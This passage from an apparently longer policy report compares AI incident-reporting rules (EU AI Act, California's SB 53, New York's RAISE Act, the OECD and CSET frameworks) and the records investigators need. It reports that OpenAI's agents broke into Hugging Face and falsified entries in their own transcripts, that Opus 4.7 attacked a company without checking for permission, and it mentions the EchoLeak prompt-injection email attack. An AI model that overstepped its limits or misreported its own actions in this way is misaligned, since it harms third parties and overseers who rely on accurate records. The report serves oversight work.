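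Hugging Face's own records match OpenAI's, so the false entries don't cast doubt on the break-in itself. They matter more for details such as which agent ran a particular command, where the transcript may be the only evidence.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

The agreement Anthropic signed for its own four incidents gives METR more freedom to investigate than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents to look for a wider pattern. It can also talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

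In July, Anthropic had also planned to let METR sample from the relevant models. At OpenAI, METR couldn't do this with the main model. With sampling access, investigators could repeat the comparison behind the 79% figure using their own wording. They could also give the copies the original prompt to see how much of the gap remains.

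## What reporting rules ask for

Developers have largely chosen what to disclose about their incidents, but lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have begun to limit that choice. Regulators could also draw on two published lists of questions, one in the OECD's common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, and the other in *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

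| Text | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| OECD common reporting framework (2025) | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Waiting for the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 and August 2028 | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but the legal duty behind it applies | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
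| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| CSET's components (2025) | Proposal | None |

The European deadlines depend on the harm. A developer has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report most other cases. The code of practice adds a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must tell national authorities about serious incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice issued with draft guidance and a template, gave August 2026 as the starting date. The EU then postponed the high-risk rules. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. According to Orrick's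 *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 73 should therefore have little to apply to before December 2027.

The models in this report's main cases are general-purpose models, which the draft guidance does not cover, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out. They come under Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The code of practice sets out how its signatories can meet that duty. In November 2025 the Commission published a separate template for these reports. Its fields follow the code, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

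### What triggers a report

A developer can suffer a serious break-in by its own agents and still have no clear duty to report it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53, which New York has adopted too:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or injury;
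- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face incident killed or injured nobody, and its known damage is far below SB 53's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception, because OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but ExploitGym tested hacking skill, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI's duty to report would then depend on whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue that either way. The Claude incidents look even less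 likely to qualify, because Anthropic found no knowing dishonesty.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticise rules that wait for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next. They propose eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order to decide whether an incident needs an international response:

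1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how certain is that?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Did the model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
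7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

A weapon, a leak of weights or a loss of control leads to immediate escalation, even before any harm is confirmed. A near miss can lead to a lower-level alert. Gomez and her co-authors justify acting this early when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

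Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. GTG-1002 led to immediate escalation, and the Hugging Face incident presumably would too, because it involved loss of control. However, the criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. AI's involvement is often still unknown early in an investigation, so a strict test of causation at the start could screen out the cases that most need investigating. Ten cases is also a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might classify them differently.

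### Which questions the forms contain

The table compares the texts with this report's eight questions. A dash means that neither the text nor published descriptions of it mention a field for that question.

| Question | OECD | Article 73 template | EU code | California and New York | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Autonomy and use | Product identity only | Model and its outputs | — | Model documentation |
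| Preconditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes |
| Frequency | — | — | Related near misses | — | Rate of harm to those affected |
| Reproducibility | — | — | — | — | — |
| Monitoring latency | Some dates | Start, detection and end dates | Start and end dates | Date only | Dates and response |
| Safeguards | — | — | Failures, as part of the cause | — | Yes |
| Damage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as grounds for reporting | Yes |
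| Counterfactual human capability | — | — | — | — | — |

Most of the forms cover when the incident happened, what harm it did, which system was involved and what probably caused it. California requires much less. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened, and say whether the model was being used internally. A regulator could learn from such a report that something had gone wrong, but little about why.

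Reporting forms that cover the same subject can still collect different information. Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's approach with those of the OECD and CSET, and found that the Commission's fields on impact focus narrowly on users. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's research model, and the security vendors that installed Mythos 5's package were not using Claude. A form that counted only affected users could therefore record no victims in either case. The OECD covers a wider range of people and organisations, and CSET's list records whether those affected were users.

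Two fields concern frequency, but neither measures propensity. CSET's field covers how often affected people experience the harm. The code's field covers patterns connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. This is closer to a measure of propensity, but the code doesn't require a denominator.

None of the texts covers whether the behaviour happened again when someone re-ran the model, or what the attacker could have done without the model. The first escalation criterion comes close, because applying it involves deciding whether the harm would have happened without the AI, but a yes or no doesn't show how much difference the AI made. Regulators probably left this out because they had in mind events like a medical device misreading a scan, where there is no attacker.

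### The records behind the answers

A completed form is hard to check without the underlying records. Ezell and colleagues link each possible cause of an agent's failure to the records that could confirm it. System factors cover training and feedback data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are errors in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The researchers use these labels to describe behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind.

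In the Claude incidents, Mythos 5's misreading of the evidence would count as an error in understanding, and Opus 4.7's failure to check for permission would count as an error in deciding.

The framework divides the records into three kinds, and separates what belongs in a report from what a developer should keep for investigators:

- **Activity logs:** the report can contain redacted extracts. The developer should keep the full inputs, outputs and reasoning text, with timestamps, for every component of the system.
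- **System documentation:** the report should give the exact version and any runtime settings that aren't sensitive. The developer should keep training details and a log of changes, and be able to give investigators secure access to the same version.
- **Tool information:** the report should describe each tool and what it lets the agent do. The developer should keep a record of how the agent got access, what it did and what errors occurred.

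EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, shows why these records matter. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the email's hidden commands for the user's request or had identified them as coming from someone else and followed them anyway. The two explanations call for different fixes, and the reasoning text might show which is right.

Reporting rules can fail if logs are deleted before anyone discovers the incident. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation. If an incident in a customer's session went unnoticed for six months, as the company's January incident did, the logs could be deleted five months before anyone looked for them. Ezell and his co-authors suggest keeping logs longer when an agent has risky tools or tasks, even if nobody has reported a problem.

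### Speed against completeness

A fast report lets other people protect themselves, but the first explanation may be wrong. Anthropic identified three of its incidents on 24 July 2026, so a 15-day limit would have expired on 8 August. Its diagnosis changed in September. A regulator that accepted only one report would have received either a prompt report with the wrong explanation or a better one more than a month later.

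Waiting to report can also cause harm. If Google knew in May 2026 about its models' break-ins during Irregular's exercise, a one-page notice to a regulator could have led Irregular's other customers to check their networks. Anthropic did not stop its own tests until late July.

Regulators can avoid much of this conflict by asking for reports in stages. Under the EU code, a developer sends an initial report, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. Sidhu and colleagues propose linking the reports with a shared number and having the reporter mark dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown. Otherwise, readers may not be able to tell whether a blank field means that nobody was harmed or that nobody has checked.

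The eight questions would divide between the stages roughly as follows.

| Question | First notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Model, version and observed actions | Difficulty of each step, resources and failed attempts |
| Preconditions | Suspected causes, labelled as suspected | Results of changing one condition at a time |
| Frequency | Other known cases | Rate, denominator and method of search |
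| Reproducibility | Confirmation that the records are safe | Results of replays and outside checks |
| Monitoring latency | Start and detection dates, estimated if necessary | Time to signal, interpretation, containment, notification and disclosure |
| Safeguards | Which were on and which were off | What each one did, with misses and false alarms |
| Damage | Known victims, and whether the harm continues | Confirmed losses, and which systems investigators searched |
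| Counterfactual human capability | Nothing | Comparison with the best alternative, for serious misuse |

The first notice should also give potential victims any indicators of compromise, since these lose value quickly. An estimate of what a criminal could have done with another tool can come later, because nobody has to act on it within two days. Asking for it that early would probably produce a guess, which newspapers might then repeat for months.

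### What remains disputed

Experts disagree about which fields should be mandatory. Some facts, such as the number of people harmed, may be unavailable when the first report is due. Sidhu and her co-authors propose a form that requires the dates, the model and version, the kinds of harm and the suspected causes. Victim numbers, economic damage and existing safeguards are optional.

Letting a large developer skip the safeguards field is hard to justify. An engineer can usually look up within a day which classifiers were switched on, whereas counting victims can take months. An optional field also lets a company omit the fact most likely to embarrass it. Users and journalists reporting somebody else's system can't be expected to know which safeguards were on, so the form could make the field mandatory for developers only.

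The purpose of the reports is also unsettled. Regulators need long technical documents if they want to work out causes from the reports themselves, but a page may be enough if they only want to decide which incidents to investigate. Dixon and Frase would support the forms with an independent agency modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Such an agency could take on the work that needs the most resources, including replays and tests of safeguards, so the developer wouldn't have to do it all alone.

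Even simple fields need better definitions. An incident's "end date" could be the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Repeated failures could also count as one incident or several. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, which one regulator might record as one incident and another as four.

### Objections to fuller reports

The most practical objection is that thorough reviews take too much staff time. Suppose developers had to report 10,000 minor incidents and near misses a year. A regulator that spent two hours on each would need about ten full-time reviewers, but if each case needed 200 hours of replays and interviews, it would need about a thousand. Dixon and Frase would include near misses in a mandatory system but leave out general risks and unsafe conditions, because too many reports could overwhelm it. A fair compromise would be to require the short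 first notice for every qualifying event, and answers to the full set of questions only for severe cases or groups of cases that share a cause.

Companies also worry about legal exposure. A candid account of a disabled safeguard could help a victim sue, and full transcripts may contain private data. Ezell and his co-authors acknowledge that unclear liability can discourage companies from keeping records at all. International aviation rules partly address this problem by providing for investigations that don't assign blame. An AI regulator could similarly receive the full record in confidence and publish a redacted version. But victims still need enough information to seek compensation, so confidentiality shouldn't prevent them from learning what the developer's model did.

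A third objection is that demanding forms will discourage voluntary reports. This concern is serious in the case of users, who notice things that companies miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The best reply is to give users a shorter form. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, and in a later brief they ask citizens for only the essentials.

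The objection is weaker for developers. Voluntary reporting hasn't produced a broad supply of information, so stricter rules would put less at risk. When Agarwal and Nene examined the AI Incident Database in 2024, four named contributors had submitted about half of its 657 incidents. Gomez and colleagues also say that developers usually see the early signs of danger first but have the least incentive to report them.

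Mandatory reporting can still give developers a reason not to look for incidents. The deadlines generally start when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report. If a rule penalised Anthropic for what its search found but required nothing of a competitor that hadn't looked, the competitor would benefit from not looking. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to do a minimum level of monitoring and to state how many runs they searched, even when they found nothing.
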